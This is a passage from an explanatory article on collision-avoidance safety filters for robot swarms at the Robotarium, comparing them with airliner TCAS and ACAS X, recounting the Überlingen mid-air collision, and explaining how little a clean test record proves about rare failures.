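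The designers chose this arrangement to make the robots more reliable, the data easier to record and the safety guarantee easier to establish. It also prevents robots from running different filters or disagreeing with their neighbours about where they are, two problems described in earlier sections.

The same 2016 paper compares the computing time of the central filter with that of a decentralised version:

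| Robots | Central filter | Decentralised filter, per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 40 | 11.6 ms | 3.5 ms |
| 100 | 78.0 ms | 5.4 ms |

With 100 robots, the central filter would take longer than the 33 ms between two camera images. The decentralised version stays fast because each robot only has to consider neighbours within 20 cm, and at most 26 robots fit into that space without violating the minimum distance. But the researchers calculated every robot's correction on one computer, rather than on the robots themselves, and divided the total time by the number of robots.

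Users could switch the filter off if their program passed a test in simulation. The test ran the program 50 times with random errors in the robots' motion, starting positions and measured positions. It added up the kinetic energy the robots lost in collisions and compared the total with a limit. This limit protected the hardware but allowed a few gentle bumps.

In two of the first experiments by outside teams, the filter kept robots from colliding. A team from the University of Texas at Dallas had six robots form a hexagon, and a team from the University of Illinois had robots gather at one place while one of them worked against the rest. Both teams' algorithms treated robots as points and included no collision avoidance, so the experiments depended on the filter.

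### What went wrong at the Robotarium

The designers compared 30,000 measurements with the standard equations for the robots' motion and found that the robots turned at only 46% of the predicted rate and drove at 81% to 86% of the predicted speed. After they corrected the simulator to match, the simulated and real paths in a test drive differed by 5 mm on average.

Other faults had nothing to do with motion. During three endurance tests of the automatic charging system, lasting 140 to 240 minutes, staff had to step in three times because a robot's software had frozen. In an early remote experiment, the server kept trying to move a robot into formation when that robot was not in the arena. Georgia Tech's *Robotarium* recounts that someone had left it switched on at a researcher's desk. A barrier function can't prevent such errors because it relies on the list of robots being correct.

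The most important failures were collisions. In 2019, Emam and colleagues reported that wheel slip and lost radio packets still kept the Robotarium from running without supervision. When robots collided, an operator had to mark the experiment to be rerun. Emam and colleagues did not report how often this happened.

They made the filter allow for errors in the robots' motion. In the earlier example, two robots 2 m apart may approach each other at a combined 0.75 m/s. If slipping wheels could make each robot approach 0.05 m/s faster than its command, the filter must limit the commanded speeds to a combined 0.65 m/s. At the minimum distance, it must command the robots to separate at 0.1 m/s, because they might otherwise drift closer.

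At the Robotarium, each wheel can turn at up to 25 radians per second, and the new filter allows for an error of up to 5 radians per second in either direction. For a robot with a top speed of 40 cm/s, that is an error of 8 cm/s. The errors affect the barrier function h linearly, so the worst case always has both wheels' errors at an extreme. The filter therefore needs to check just four combinations for each pair of robots, and its average computing time rose only from 4.0 to 4.5 ms.

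Emam and colleagues tested the new filter by repeatedly sending 22 robots across a circle, so that all their paths met in the middle. With the ordinary filter, at least two robots were too close for a total of 138 seconds, mostly when the team was crowded near the centre. This never happened with the new filter. Their results table omits the total running time, so the 138 seconds can't be converted into a failure rate. They also don't report whether the new filter's extra caution slowed the crossings.

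The new filter's guarantee is narrower than the result suggests, because the published formula for a pair assumes that both robots have the same wheel errors at the same moment. For some combinations of headings, the effects of the two robots' errors cancel in the formula and the filter adds no margin, even though one robot's wheels may slip while the other's grip. A filter for independent errors would have to add up the worst case for each robot.

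Lost packets can also cause errors larger than the assumed maximum. If a robot driving at full speed misses the command to stop, its wheel speed is off by 25 radians per second, five times that maximum. The clean result suggests that the errors in this experiment were usually smaller or shorter.

### How airliners avoid each other

For decades, airliners have used a comparable system, the *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (TCAS). Most airliners carry it, and it works independently of air traffic control. About once per second, it sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and gets the altitude from the reply itself.

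If another aircraft is on course to come too close, TCAS first warns the pilots. If the danger continues, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend", between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. TCAS is designed for pilots to begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds.

Each aircraft computes its own advisory, but the two could still collide if both climbed. When one aircraft's computer selects "climb", it sends the other aircraft a data-link message that rules out climbing above the first. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address changes its choice. Identical robots meeting at a doorway need the same kind of tie-break. If the other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS, the equipped aircraft has to avoid the collision alone.

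The newer *ACAS X* family keeps the data link but replaces the hand-written rules for selecting an advisory with a precomputed table. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using a discrete model of an encounter with variables such as the difference in altitude, the climb rates and the time to closest approach. A program works backwards from possible collisions and stores the expected penalty for each advisory in each state. The penalty is large for a near-collision and small for an unnecessary or reversed advisory. In flight, the computer looks up the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

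This resembles how an algorithm computes a shield, except that ACAS X weights outcomes by their probability. It can therefore avoid many needless alarms, but it does not guarantee safety in the worst case.

On airliners, TCAS and ACAS X advise the pilots and do not override them. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, but the pilots can disconnect it. The two systems are therefore not safety filters in the sense used for robots. They choose a manoeuvre, as a filter would, but a person decides whether to carry it out.

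### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. The aircraft had been flying level at 36,000 feet on crossing routes, and both had working collision-avoidance equipment (TCAS).

The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had restricted his radar system. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about either advisory. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the first advisories.

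The two advisories were complementary, as intended. The controller's instruction would probably have separated the aircraft too if the Boeing had stayed level. They collided because one crew followed its advisory while the other followed the controller. Robots with mismatched filters can fail in the same way.

The German investigators blamed the crew's decision, but they also found that the controller had acted too late, that the Swiss air traffic control company had tolerated a single controller on duty at night, and that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made clear that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller's instruction.

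Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory during an encounter but did not do so that night. The next version, 7.1, is better at detecting when another aircraft is not following its advisory and at reversing its own advisory in response.

### What a clean record can show about rare failures

Suppose a team of robots completes n independent runs without a collision. The true collision rate per run could still be as high as the value p at which such luck would have a 5% chance:

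(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n for large n.

After one run without a collision, the 95% confidence upper limit on the collision rate is 95% per run. After ten such runs the limit is 26%, and after 300 it is 1%. To show with the same confidence that collisions happen less than once per million hours, a fleet would need about three million hours without one, equivalent to 342 robots running day and night for a year.

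The number of hours can also be misleading, because robots that never meet don't test the filter. The repeated swaps at the Robotarium were a much harder test than the same time spent on ordinary users' experiments, because all 22 robots, which form 231 pairs, had to cross the same spot. The calculation also assumes that later use resembles the test, so even a thousand successful runs on a clean laboratory floor are little evidence of how the filter would do on a wet one.

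One failure in a trial is enough to disprove an assumption. The Robotarium's collisions showed that wheel slip and packet loss matter in practice. The later paper *The Robotarium* lists wheel slip, communication delays, motor behaviour, computing time and sensor noise among the effects that simple simulators often leave out.

The developers of ACAS X could not measure collision rates by waiting for aircraft to collide, so they tested the system on very large numbers of simulated encounters, generated from statistical models of recorded radar tracks. Such tests can cover encounter geometries that a flight test would hardly ever produce, but they miss whatever the models leave out, such as an unexpected instruction from an air traffic controller.

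Near misses can reveal some of these gaps. In January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft almost collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. A robot team can collect similar evidence by recording how close h comes to zero, how often a program has no solution and how much the robots' motion differs from their commands. Near misses, unsolvable programs and motion errors are much more common than collisions, so a trial of a few hours can measure them.
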